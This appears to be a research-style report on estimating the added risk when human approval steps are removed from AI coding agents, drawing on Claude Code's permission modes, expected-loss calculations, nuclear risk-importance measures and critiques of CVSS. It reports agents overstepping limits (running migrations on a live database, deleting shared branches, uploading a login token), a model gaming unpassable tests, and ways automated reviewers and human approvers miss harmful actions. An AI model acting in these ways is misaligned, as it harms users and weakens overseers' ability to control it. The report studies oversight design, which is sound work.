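# Estimating the risk added when human approval is removed from AI agents

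## What an approval step is and how agents lose them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools. It runs commands, edits files, sends messages or makes payments itself, then reads the result and continues, whereas a chatbot produces text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats an agent as a system with four parts: the language model, the software that passes the model's requests to tools (the "harness"), the environment where those requests take effect, and the person or institution that assigned the task. The harness matters most here because it is where someone can insert a pause.

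An action is one tool call by an agent, such as running a command, sending a message or making a payment. An approval step is a point where an action waits until an approver, either a person or another model, allows or denies it. Approval steps take time and attention, so users and vendors keep removing them. Each time they do, they lose a chance to stop a mistake before it happens.

### One coding task, action by action

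Suppose a company's customer database keeps each full name in a single field. A developer asks a coding agent to split it into first name and last name, and to open a pull request, which is a request to merge the change into the team's shared code. A shortened run might look like this:

1. Search the code and read the files that use the name field.
2. Edit those files.
3. Run a migration, a command that changes the structure of a database. This one adds two columns, copies the names across and deletes the old column.
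4. Run the tests.
5. Commit the change, which records it in the project's history on the developer's own machine.
6. Push the commit to the team's shared repository.
7. Open the pull request.

Most of these actions are routine, but the migration is risky because the command takes the database's address from a configuration file. Running it on a test copy does no harm, but if the file points to the live database, the website loses a column it depends on, and recovering the original names requires finding a backup.

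Agents do make this kind of mistake. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the coding agent Claude Code, has an internal log of agent misbehaviour, and *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from it. One agent attempted migrations on a live production database. Another misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of the code) from a shared repository. A third uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic describes the model as "overeager" in all three cases. They are examples of overreach, meaning actions that go beyond what the user authorised, whether or not they do harm.

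### From approving everything to checking nothing

Under the strictest arrangement, a developer must approve every action and can in principle stop any of them. But the approval prompt shows the command, not its consequences. A migration command that reads its target from a configuration file looks the same whichever database it will change. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, advises asking before each approval exactly which files, account or host the command touches, and whether anyone can reverse it. For the migration, answering those questions means opening the configuration file, which a developer clicking through the fortieth prompt of the afternoon probably won't do.

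A developer can reduce the number of approval steps by requiring approval only for some categories of action. For example, file edits might run freely while most commands and anything that touches the network still wait. The developer can no longer stop a bad edit in advance, but that does little harm when version control keeps the earlier text, and the migration still needs approval. The added risk depends heavily on which actions the exempt category includes. In Claude Code, the mode that automatically approves edits also approves `rm`, the command that deletes files, inside the project folder, and version control cannot restore a file it never recorded.

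Next, the person can hand the decision to an automated reviewer, a model that allows, blocks or escalates actions. The developer then sets limits beforehand and decides only the escalated cases. Whether the migration goes ahead depends on whether the reviewer identifies it as a production migration, which Claude Code's reviewer blocks by default. But when Claude Code itself sends an action for review, it removes the contents of files the agent has read, so that hostile text in them cannot influence the decision. If the command doesn't name the live database, the reviewer may be no better able to identify the migration than the developer was.

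A person can also just watch, ready to interrupt. This leaves no approval step, because each action goes ahead unless somebody stops it in time. Our developer could still stop the run before the push and the pull request, but stopping the migration would mean spotting the problem and hitting a key in the second or two before the command finishes. Soldani warns that interrupting does not undo completed file changes and cannot recall an external action. Zhu and Cai argue more generally that having a takeover button available does not prove that control is effective. Watching works reasonably well when a run drifts off course over twenty minutes, but it does very little against a single fast, destructive command.

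A developer who reviews the work only afterwards can still refuse to merge the finished pull request, which keeps bad code out of the shared project. But the migration has already run, so the developer can only repair any damage. Claude Code saves checkpoints that a user can rewind to, but according to Soldani, they systematically miss files changed only by shell commands, most edits by subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts), and everything that has already left the machine, such as messages and pushed commits.

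Finally, nobody checks the agent's work. The agent runs overnight, its changes merge automatically and no one reads the log, so people can prevent only what they ruled out before the run began.

The order is not a strict ranking, since someone who approves by reflex may well prevent less than a decent automated reviewer. Teams also mix these arrangements, often combining an automated reviewer during the run with a human review of the pull request. The finer steps are still worth keeping apart. Zhu and Cai use a coarser scale of delegated authority, which runs from recommendation, through reversible action under approval, to direct action, and it does not distinguish an agent that someone is watching from one that nobody is watching.

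### What the agent can reach

Other controls limit what an agent can do whether or not anyone is watching. Some are permissions, which determine the accounts, files and commands the agent can use. If the agent has a password only for the test database, the migration cannot touch the live one, even if someone approves it. Others are sandboxes, which restrict the files and network connections that a running command can reach. According to the University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code, Claude Code checks its own permission rules before a tool runs, while the operating system enforces the sandbox whatever the command does.

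Soldani classes instructions such as "never touch production" in an agent's project notes as advisory, and argues that confusing them with enforced controls is the most common cause of loss of control. Sandboxes also have gaps. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands but not the built-in file tools or local connectors to other services, and a sandboxed command can still delete the folder it is working in.

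Anthropic's term "permission modes" can be misleading, because these settings mostly concern approval. In its documentation, Anthropic clearly distinguishes the modes, which determine whether Claude asks before an action, from sandboxes and other isolation, which determine "what an action can reach once it runs". *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, by Stein, Cihon and colleagues, makes a similar distinction by scoring an agent's code on two attributes, impact and oversight.

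The risk added by removing approval depends on what the agent can reach, so there is no single figure for it, and any estimate has to describe that access. Removing approvals adds almost no risk in a disposable container with no network access and no valuable files, but on a laptop that holds production passwords it could lead to a company losing its customer records.

### Claude Code's permission modes

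Claude Code is a convenient example because it offers most of these arrangements as settings. The table is based on Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, with an added description of what the person still does in each mode.

| Mode | What runs without asking | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reads only | Approving most edits, commands and network access |
| Accept edits | Reads, file edits and common file commands in the project folder | Approving other commands; checking edits afterwards |
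| Plan | Reads, plus commands that the automated reviewer clears, where available | Approving a plan before the agent edits any code |
| Auto | Everything, subject to automated review | Answering escalations; setting rules in advance |
| Don't ask | Only tools that someone approved in advance | Writing the list in advance |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Choosing an isolated place to run it |

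The "don't ask" mode removes the human from the run without lifting the restrictions on the agent. Claude Code refuses any action that would have needed an approval prompt, so the agent can do less than in auto mode.

Auto mode handles an action in a fixed order. It applies the user's own rules first, so an explicit "deny" blocks the action and an explicit "ask" brings up a prompt. Reads and edits inside the project folder then pass without review, except for a few protected files and the first read outside the folder. Nearly everything else goes to the automated reviewer, which Anthropic calls the classifier. In the name-field task, the search and the edits would pass without review. The migration would go to the classifier, and so would the tests unless a rule already covers them. The default policy allows a push to the project's own repository and a pull request that matches the user's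 request, if neither sends out secrets or sensitive data. It blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and normally looks for another route without waiting for a person. The user gets a notification and can approve the blocked action by hand. Claude Code goes back to prompting the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The person now handles exceptions instead of deciding each case, and Anthropic's own tests show that the reviewer lets some dangerous actions through.

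Even bypass mode stops the agent before a few actions, including commands that would delete the user's whole home directory. Since version 2.1.311, a user can turn off the home directory stop too, with a setting whose name contains the words "even more dangerously skip permissions".

### How the approvals went away

Users rarely refused manual prompts even before Claude Code made auto mode the default. Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, so they were evidently willing to say no when the question seemed worth reading.

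Anthropic takes the high acceptance rate as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. That is plausible, but the rate alone cannot establish it, because a perfectly careful approver would also accept 97 of every 100 proposed actions if 97 were harmless. The rate does show the burden on approvers, who answered dozens of prompts for every one they turned down.

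Many users had already found ways around the approval prompts. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. About 62% had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. A prompt for a shell command can also include an option to approve it and switch to auto mode, so the user gives up later approvals while granting one. Approving a plan can also switch the agent to auto mode. Helper agents inherit bypass mode from the agent that started them.

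Before auto mode, Claude Code asked by default about every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced the new mode on 24 March as a preview for one type of subscription, and it became generally available on 10 July. On 14 August Anthropic began making it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. The company extended the default to every plan and provider on 28 September, according to its changelog. Anthropic's current documentation lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode from version 2.1.283 for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. In October the company said that most of its other Claude apps would follow on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

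A new user of Claude Code who changes no settings now starts with a model as the approver. Users and administrators can still choose Manual, and organisations using Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, start in Manual by default. Scripted runs also start in Manual from version 2.1.302. In those runs, Claude Code denies an action that needs approval if nothing has been set up to grant it.

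Whether that user is worse off is an open question. Anthropic argues that the user is better off, because a model that checks every risky action does better than people who approve nearly all of them, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The dispute is about expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. How much does each step down in supervision add to expected loss, and can anyone measure it? For the developer with the name field, an answer would require knowing how often agents aim migrations at live databases and how often a person in that position would have noticed.

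## The risk added by removing one approval step

The marginal risk of removing an approval step is the expected loss with the step removed minus the expected loss with it in place. Estimating it requires describing both situations, including what the agent can reach and which other safeguards remain. For the developer who wants the name field split, the situations differ in whether an approval prompt appears before the migration.

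Several other quantities are also called risk. Severity is how bad an event would be, regardless of how often it occurs, so wiping a live customer database is severe even if no agent ever does it. The US nuclear regulator's page on its reactor risk study, NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project*, gives the traditional definition of risk as likelihood multiplied by consequences, and severity is only the consequences. Total risk is the whole expected loss from running the agent under one arrangement. Residual risk is the part that remains with the safeguards in place. Even when residual risk is large, removing an approval step that never stops anything adds no risk.

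*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses "marginal risk" differently, to mean the risk added by using language models for an activity, compared with a world where nobody uses them for it. In this report, the agent is used in both situations, and the baseline is the agent with the approval step in place.

### The formula

Agents can do harm in very different ways, from deleting a scratch file to emailing out a customer list, so the estimate has to go one kind of action at a time. If removing the step changes nothing else, then for each kind of action:

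**marginal risk = number of actions × base rate × share that only this approver stops × loss after recovery**

The base rate is the share of the agent's proposed actions that would do harm if carried out. The loss after recovery includes the cost of repair and depends on how soon somebody notices the harm. The marginal risk of removing the step is the sum of the results for all kinds of action.

The third factor is easy to get wrong because an approver's catch rate, the share of harmful proposed actions that the approver stops, includes actions that a sandbox or another reviewer would have stopped anyway. If a developer denies a migration that the agent had no password to run, the denial raises their catch rate but prevents no loss. A later check may also catch the harm. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that most agents at the time ran from start to finish and left users to inspect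 the result. If users still do that inspection, removing an approval prompt halfway through the run mainly exposes them to harm that the inspection would come too late to prevent, such as a message already sent.

Estimating risk separately for each kind of action also avoids a misleading average. An approver who accepts every file edit without reading it but reads every payment request has a poor overall catch rate, yet may prevent most of the loss.

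Approval has drawbacks, and anyone deciding whether to remove it has to subtract them from the marginal risk. The agent sits idle while it waits, the approver loses time, and some refusals block useful, harmless work. Approval prompts also cause the fatigue that Anthropic describes, which makes the approver less careful with other prompts. If forty pointless prompts make a developer careless about the forty-first, removing the forty could raise the catch rate on the prompts that matter. The marginal risk of removing them would then be negative, even without counting the time saved.

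### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent proposes 100,000 actions a month, all of one kind. One in 1,000 is harmful, or 100 a month, and each harmful action that goes through costs $500 after recovery. A human approver catches 60% of the harmful actions and an automated reviewer catches 80%. The two are independent, so the human also catches 60% of the harmful actions that the reviewer misses.

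| Safeguards in place | Harmful actions that pass | Expected loss per month |
|---|---|---|
| Human and reviewer | 8 | $4,000 |
| Reviewer only | 20 | $10,000 |
| Human only | 40 | $20,000 |
| Neither | 100 | $50,000 |

The reviewer misses 20 harmful actions and the human catches 12 of those, so removing the human lets the 12 through and adds $6,000 a month. If there is no reviewer, the same human with the same catch rate stops 60 harmful actions, and removing the human adds $30,000 a month.

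The order of removal matters for the same reason. Removing both safeguards adds $46,000 a month in either order, but the amount each removal adds depends on which comes first. If human approval goes first, its removal adds $6,000 and removing the reviewer afterwards adds $40,000. If the reviewer goes first, its removal adds $16,000 and removing human approval afterwards adds $30,000. A company that removes safeguards one by one, judging each against those that remain, will tend to find that the early removals add little. The estimate for an early removal also goes out of date as soon as the company removes another safeguard.

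If the human spends five seconds on each action and their time costs $60 an hour, approving 100,000 actions takes about 139 hours and costs roughly $8,300. Removing the human therefore saves about $2,300 a month on balance if the reviewer is in place, but the human is well worth keeping if there is no reviewer.

Review breaks even at 3.6 seconds per action, which is hardly enough time to open a configuration file and see which database a migration will change. But if a rule could send the human only the riskiest 2% of actions, without losing any of the 12 useful catches, the human could spend three minutes on each for the same money. Reviewing fewer actions is therefore an alternative to keeping or dropping the step, and much of the gain may come from it.

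### Safeguards that miss the same actions

The $6,000 figure depends on the human and the reviewer catching harmful actions independently of each other. If the reviewer catches everything the human catches and 20 more, then 20 harmful actions pass with or without the human, and removing the human adds no risk. If the human instead catches all 20 that the reviewer misses, none pass with both in place, and removing the human adds $10,000. The same two catch rates are therefore consistent with any marginal risk between zero and $10,000.

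*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) applies a standard result in probability, the Fréchet bounds, to this problem. The share of cases that two checkers both get wrong cannot exceed the error rate of the better one. It falls below the product of their error rates only if their errors are anti-correlated, meaning each tends to be right where the other is wrong. In the example, the better checker's miss rate is 20% and the product is 8%, so the two checkers together miss between 8% and 20% unless their errors are anti-correlated. Finding the actual rate requires running both checkers on the same actions.

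Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, did this with automated checkers and 560 written examples of agent actions that ought to be blocked. Two language models that each missed 10.5% of the actions missed 5.2% together, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. When one of these models was paired with 174 fixed text-matching rules, which missed 13.4% alone, the pair missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts. Yang doesn't claim to have shown that the rules and the models are independent, because the planned statistical tests for that failed. The study also didn't include an attacker who adapted to the checks.

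Another of Yang's results shows that a safeguard's own catch rate can overstate how much it adds to other safeguards. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's misses by a fifth. But any three of the four model reviewers together already stopped every additional action these rules caught, so adding the rules to those reviewers caught nothing new.

Overlap between the errors of people and models is harder to estimate. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, put 3,957 questions from safety-related tasks to groups of three people. The groups answered 62.5% of them correctly, but only 36.7% of those that Anthropic's model Sonnet got wrong. People who saw candidate answers from Sonnet answered 20.6% of those same questions correctly.

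If the human in the worked example caught 36.7% of the reviewer's misses, removing the approval step would add about $3,700 a month instead of $6,000. At 20.6%, it would add about $2,100. These rates come from answering questions, which is a different task from approving actions, so they give only a rough sense of how large the correction could be. They suggest that showing approvers the reviewer's opinion could make them less useful as a second check.

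Other evidence points towards less overlap. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) covers reviews of instruction files, the documents that set out how coding agents should behave in a project. In 109 of the 139 cases where people and AI reviewers had reviewed the same AI-written file, the people raised a concern that the AI had missed. The AI reviewers commented heavily on formatting and broken references, while people more often noticed what was missing or untrue. A human approver who knows what the user wanted might also catch problems that an AI misses, though approvers have far less time per decision than people reviewing a document.

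The risk added by removing an approval step depends heavily on whether the approver has information that the automated reviewer lacks. The same issue arises in layer of protection analysis, a method that safety engineers in the process industries use to multiply the failure rates of successive safeguards. Britain's workplace safety regulator warns that the method requires independent layers and that demonstrating independence is "problematic" for a human operator, who may, for example, rely on the same sensor as the control system (HSE, 2016). Similarly, the developer and the automated reviewer may both see only a migration command that doesn't name its database. A developer who wrote an ambiguous instruction may also misread the resulting action.

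Safeguards can also depend on each other by design. Many automated reviewers escalate cases they can't settle to a human. One model in Yang's test escalated 47 of the 560 actions, and its miss rate was 1.4% if those escalations count as caught and 9.8% if they don't. Removing the human who answers escalations can therefore weaken the reviewer, unless escalated actions stay blocked when no one answers, as they do by default in Claude Code's scripted runs.

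The influence may also run the other way, with people approving more overreaching actions when another control screens actions first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people approved 40.3% of prompts for overreaching actions when every action needed their approval, 46.1% when a model reviewed actions first, and 66.8% when they had written rules to decide which actions needed a prompt. The last figure may be higher partly because of which actions the rules sent to people, so the experiment doesn't prove that the rules made them more permissive. The differences are still a good reason not to assume that a catch rate measured in one design applies to another.

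The risk added by removing an approval step therefore depends on which other safeguards are in place at the time. An estimate like "$6,000 a month" is meaningful only with a list of those safeguards and the order in which the team plans to remove them.

### Risk achievement worth

Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem in deciding which of a reactor's many safety features mattered most. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) defined risk achievement worth in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* to identify the features that most need to stay reliable. In its usual form, it is the risk with a safeguard gone divided by the risk with it present. They also defined risk reduction worth to identify the features whose improvement would reduce risk the most.

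In the worked example, the number of harmful actions that pass rises from 8 to 20 when the human is removed, so the human's risk achievement worth is 20/8, or 2.5. Removing the reviewer instead raises the number to 40, so the reviewer's risk achievement worth is 40/8, or 5. If the reviewer already catches every harmful action the human catches, the human's risk achievement worth is 1, because the same number pass with or without the human.

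If every harmful action costs the same and removing the approval step changes nothing else, the number of actions, the base rate and the loss per harmful action cancel out of the ratio. A team could therefore calculate 2.5 from a test of what each safeguard misses, without knowing that 1 action in 1,000 is harmful or that each harmful action costs $500.

That convenience is also the ratio's main weakness, because the same ratio can correspond to very different losses. The human's risk achievement worth is 2.5 both with the reviewer in place (20/8) and without it (100/40), but removing the human adds $6,000 of loss in the first case and $30,000 in the second. A high ratio may also just mean that the initial risk was very low.

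In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards described further limits of these measures to the US nuclear regulator. One is that engineers usually calculate them for one component at a time, although a decision may affect a whole group. If two identical automated reviewers catch the same 80 of 100 harmful actions, each has a risk achievement worth of 1, because removing one leaves the other to catch the same 80. Someone who removed both because of those values would let through all 100 harmful actions instead of 20, multiplying the risk by five.

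The committee also noted that the results are only as good as the risk model behind them, and that an incomplete treatment of human performance distorts them. Analysts also used different cut-offs. Some rated a component highly significant if its risk achievement worth was above 2.0 and a second measure also passed a threshold. Nobody knew how these cut-offs related to the actual risk of an accident.

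The committee concluded that the best way to make decisions is to calculate how each option changes the risk itself, though it accepted that this is sometimes hard. The same approach makes sense for approval steps, so a team should use the difference in dollars when it can estimate it. The ratio is a fallback for teams that know what their safeguards miss but not how often their agents go wrong.

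### When removal changes behaviour

The formula holds the number of actions, the base rate and the loss fixed. Marginal risk is defined more broadly, as the difference in expected loss between the two situations as they would really be. If removing the step changes what the agent or the user does, the estimator has to work out the expected loss separately for each situation and then subtract. Suppose the agent in the worked example proposed twice as many harmful actions once the human was gone. All 40 would go through, compared with the 8 that passed before, and removal would add $16,000 instead of $6,000.

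*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested whether an agent's behaviour depends on whether it expects a check. The experiment used 60 coding tasks with tests that no correct solution could pass, so any pass was a cheat. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of them. Adding a sentence to its instructions announcing that a person would review the work afterwards cut that number to 6. Announcing an AI reviewer instead cut it to 8.

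The announcements may have worked mostly by reminding the model of a rule, rather than by making it expect someone to look. A sentence that told the model not to special-case the tests, without mentioning a reviewer, cut the cheating to 1. Ghosh also gave the model a second command-line tool, falsely described as unrecorded, and the model didn't move its cheating there. If the reminder was what mattered, a team that removes an approval step could keep much of the benefit by stating the rule in the agent's instructions.

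Cheating on a test is also very different from deleting a database, and a review afterwards is different from an approval beforehand. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) found a much weaker effect in a group of agents that shared a chat. When told that a human auditor reviewed the chat, the agents posted twice as much about their own tasks but cheated only slightly less. Most of those posts flagged the contradictory test, so the agents may have seen the auditor as someone to report problems to. Removing approval could raise the base rate, but these experiments can't show by how much.

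Removing an approval step may change users' behavior more than the agent's. Someone who no longer has to answer prompts can leave an agent running overnight, or give it work on production systems that they used to do by hand. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a report on usage data from Anthropic, says that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users allow more autonomy. It suggests that experienced users also set more ambitious tasks. This fits the concern that users give agents riskier work when they no longer approve each step, but experience could explain both habits without either causing the other.

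Some users might instead delegate less. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 students use a general-purpose agent for everyday tasks. The students gave it wide freedom on low-stakes tasks but wanted to confirm anything irreversible that other people would see. If they meant it, removing the confirmation would lead them to do those tasks themselves, reducing both the risk and the benefit of delegating.

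However, people's stated preferences may not predict their behavior. In *Delegating or Doing?* (2026), participants could work through an ordinary interface or ask an assistant, and their use of the assistant didn't track how dangerous the operation was. They used it somewhat more for deletions than for updates. An estimate based on last month's tasks could therefore be too high or too low. If users take on riskier work, the extra expected loss belongs in the marginal risk, and the value of that extra work belongs with the benefits of removal.

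Some people also value approval for reasons other than prevention. *Waypoint* (2026) describes a tool in which a coding agent proposes a plan and the user authorises it before work starts. The tool is meant partly to keep a record of what the user approved, and 14 of 16 participants preferred it for large or risky changes. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also cared about being able to work out afterwards what had happened.

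Part of this value fits into the formula, because a good record shortens the investigation after an accident and so reduces the loss after recovery. The rest has to be considered separately. For example, a bank may want a named person to have authorised each large payment even if that person never refuses one. The marginal risk of removing that approval could then be zero. The bank would have to weigh accountability as a separate benefit, because raising the catch rate to reflect it would make the risk estimate wrong. The bank should also check whether the agent needs to wait for approval at all. Ghosh's experiments kept a signed log of every tool call outside the agent's reach. Such a log can show what an agent did without making it wait, but it can't show that anyone agreed to the action beforehand.

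## CVSS: how software flaws are scored, and the objections

Few teams know how often their agents go wrong or how much their approvers catch, so they may want to use an existing score instead. The usual one in software security is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. AIVSS, a scoring system for AI agents, builds on it. CVSS includes a term for whether a person must act before an attack can succeed, but this describes someone the attacker needs, not an approver who is there to stop the action.

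CVSS dates from 2004. Its owner is FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security response teams.

### How version 3.1 produces a score

An assessor rates the flaw on eight base metrics. Each rating has a fixed weight, which FIRST sets in its specification.

| Metric | What the assessor decides | Ratings and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | How close the attacker must get | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
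| Attack Complexity | Whether the attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges Required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User Interaction | Whether someone other than the attacker must take part | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope | Whether the harm crosses into other components | Unchanged or changed |
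| Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability (three metrics) | How badly the attack exposes data, alters it or stops the service | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

Scope has no weight of its own. It selects between two versions of the formula and slightly alters the weights for privileges. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, from the US standards institute, gives the simpler version, for unchanged scope:

**exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction**

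**impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]**

The score is the sum of the two, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. A flaw with no impact scores 0. Scores of 9.0 and above count as critical, 7.0 to 8.9 as high, 4.0 to 6.9 as medium and anything lower as low.

### What a person is worth in the formula

Suppose an attacker can exploit a flaw over the network, easily and without an account, and gains full control of the data and the service. The impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or 5.87. If no user has to act, the exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. The two add up to 9.76, which CVSS rounds up to 9.8.

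If a user has to act, the last 0.85 becomes 0.62. Exploitability falls to 2.84, the total to 8.71 and the score to 8.8, so the flaw drops from critical to high. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example with the same ratings, a flaw in Google Chrome that let an attacker run code through a malicious image inside a PDF once somebody opened the file.

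Removing an agent's approver should not be treated as raising its score from 8.8 to 9.8, because an approver is different from the user CVSS counts as required. A user who opens a malicious PDF is helping the attacker and probably doesn't know there is a decision to make, while an approver sees a proposed action and can refuse it. CVSS records only whether the attack needs a person, so a developer who opens the configuration file before approving a migration gets the same rating as one who approves without looking.

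The reduction is also fixed, because replacing 0.85 with 0.62 always cuts exploitability by 27%. In the earlier worked example, a human who caught 60% of harmful actions would lower the score by the same one point as a human who caught none, with or without an automated reviewer.

The reduction also does not depend on what is at stake, because the formula adds exploitability to impact. One flaw in the same study only revealed details of a web server, and scored 5.3 with no user involved. Requiring a user would lower its score to 4.3, the same one-point drop as for the flaw that gives away everything. In an expected-loss calculation, an approver who stops a $500,000 mistake is worth a thousand times as much as one who stops a $500 mistake.

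Version 4.0 of CVSS, which FIRST released in November 2023, comes a little closer to describing human approval. It divides required user interaction into passive and active, and active interaction includes accepting a prompt or a security warning, which is roughly what a developer does when approving a harmful command. It still does not measure how often people refuse.

The metric is valid for scoring flaws in the agent software itself. If hostile text in a file can make a coding agent run a command only after the developer approves it, the flaw requires user interaction. If the developer has switched approvals off, it no longer does, and the score should rise. The increase reflects the loss of a safeguard but doesn't measure how much that safeguard was stopping.

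### Where the weights come from

For version 3, FIRST's working group sorted real flaws into low, medium, high and critical, then worked with the consultancy Deloitte to adjust the formula until its scores matched those groups. The weights therefore reflect what the experts thought was severe, and the 0.62 doesn't measure how often users fall for an attack.

In *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018), Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University objected that the formula was not "empirically or theoretically justified". The version for changed scope, for example, subtracts a term raised to the fifteenth power, and it is hard to think of a reason why harm spreading between components would follow such a curve. A curve like that can fit a set of expert ratings well and still be a poor guide to scoring flaws outside the set.

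Version 4.0 dropped the formula. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification, the designers sorted about 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 groups and asked experts to compare representatives of them. The designers used the comparisons to rank the groups by severity, and experts then set the boundaries between low, medium, high and critical. Finally, the designers spread the groups across the scores available in each band, with small adjustments so that changing any one rating changes the score.

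This answers part of the objection, because a reader can now follow how the experts' judgments became a number. The judgments are still about severity, though. The designers did not check them against the losses from attacks, so the experts could agree perfectly on a ranking and still be wrong about them.

The new version also replaced Scope with separate ratings for the flawed system and for other systems that the attack reaches. It added supplemental metrics that do not affect the score. One of these, Recovery, covers whether a system comes back by itself, needs someone to restore it or is beyond repair. That distinction matters for an approval step because it affects how much loss remains after recovery.

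### Arithmetic on ranked categories

Spring and colleagues also objected to doing arithmetic on categories like "none", "low" and "high". These form an ordinal scale, which ranks the categories but doesn't specify how much worse high is than low. Any weights that keep the order would therefore fit the categories as well as CVSS's 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high.

The choice of weights can decide which of two flaws ranks higher. For example, a flaw that anyone can exploit easily over the network scores 7.5 if it has a high impact on confidentiality and no other impact. A flaw that is just as easy to exploit but has a low impact on each of confidentiality, integrity and availability scores 7.3. If the weight for "low" were 0.25 instead of 0.22, the second flaw would score 7.6 and rank above the first, even with every rating of both flaws unchanged.

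A defender of CVSS can reply that the score only has to put flaws in a sensible order, and that expert rankings are a reasonable way to get one. That is a fair answer when the score is used to decide what to patch first. Version 4.0 strengthens it by basing its scores directly on such a ranking.

Estimating marginal risk, however, requires subtracting one score from another, and a ranking doesn't support subtraction. The steps from 8.8 to 9.8 and from 4.3 to 5.3 are both one point, but there is no reason to think they represent the same amount of harm, or any particular amount. For the same reason, a team can't add up the scores of ten flaws or divide a score by the hours an approver spends. Version 4.0 has this problem too, because it still spreads the experts' ranking over a scale from 0 to 10.

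### Severity used as risk

FIRST itself agrees with the most common complaint about CVSS, which is that the score measures severity and not risk. Wunder and colleagues report that FIRST's guidance explicitly tells people not to use the score to measure risk. When ranking threats, they are supposed to also consider factors such as monetary losses and the danger of injury.

Many people use CVSS to assess risk anyway. The payment card industry adopted it in its security standard in 2007, and merchants had to show that none of their systems had a flaw scoring 4.0 or more. Of the 196 CVSS users whom Wunder and colleagues surveyed, 59% used it to prioritise flaws and 56% used it in risk assessment. Only 55% used the optional scores, which adjust the base score for a particular organisation or for the current threat.

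The confusion wastes effort. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) examined 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. More than half had a CVSS base score of 7 or higher, but only 13 were in the US cybersecurity agency CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. The catalogue misses some exploitation, but probably not enough to explain such a large difference.

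Even a flaw that doesn't exist can get a high severity score. The security firm JFrog found that AI had invented 54 of 55 flaws listed from one code repository (Constantin, 2026, *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*). The invented flaws still reached the US government's database, and one scored 10, the maximum.

FIRST can fairly say that people ignore its instructions, and using the optional metrics would help. But the score still would not be an expected loss, because a severity score leaves out how often the harm occurs.

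### Assessors who disagree

These objections would matter little for rough comparisons if trained people gave the same flaw the same score. Wunder and colleagues tested this agreement in the winter of 2020–21 with their 196 participants, who were all using CVSS at the time. Half rated themselves advanced or expert. Each participant scored four flaws from short written descriptions, and the researchers took the correct ratings from FIRST's worked examples.

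User Interaction was one of the contested metrics. In one flaw, an attacker plants code in a web page, and it runs for anyone who visits. FIRST's guidance counts the visit as user interaction, but only 58% of participants did. Their agreement was 0.02 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Whether the visit counts determines whether the flaw scores 5.4 or 6.4. So professionals could not agree on whether a person was involved at all, which is an easier question than how much protection the person provides.

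Participants were as inconsistent on Scope, with about 60% choosing one answer and 40% the other for every flaw. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." Another deliberately chose a false value for Attack Vector to lower the score to what felt right.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two flaws they had scored before, mixed with two new ones. Sixty-eight percent of them put at least one flaw in a different severity category than before, and 51 of the 118 repeat ratings changed category. Years of experience made no difference to accuracy, but people who consulted the documentation were more accurate. About 30% had never read it.

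The researchers chose metrics that experienced assessors said caused arguments, so the survey probably overstates disagreement on an ordinary flaw. Participants also knew less about each flaw than they would at work. But disagreement also appeared in the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's more recent *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), where independent evaluators produced consistent scores only 12% of the time.

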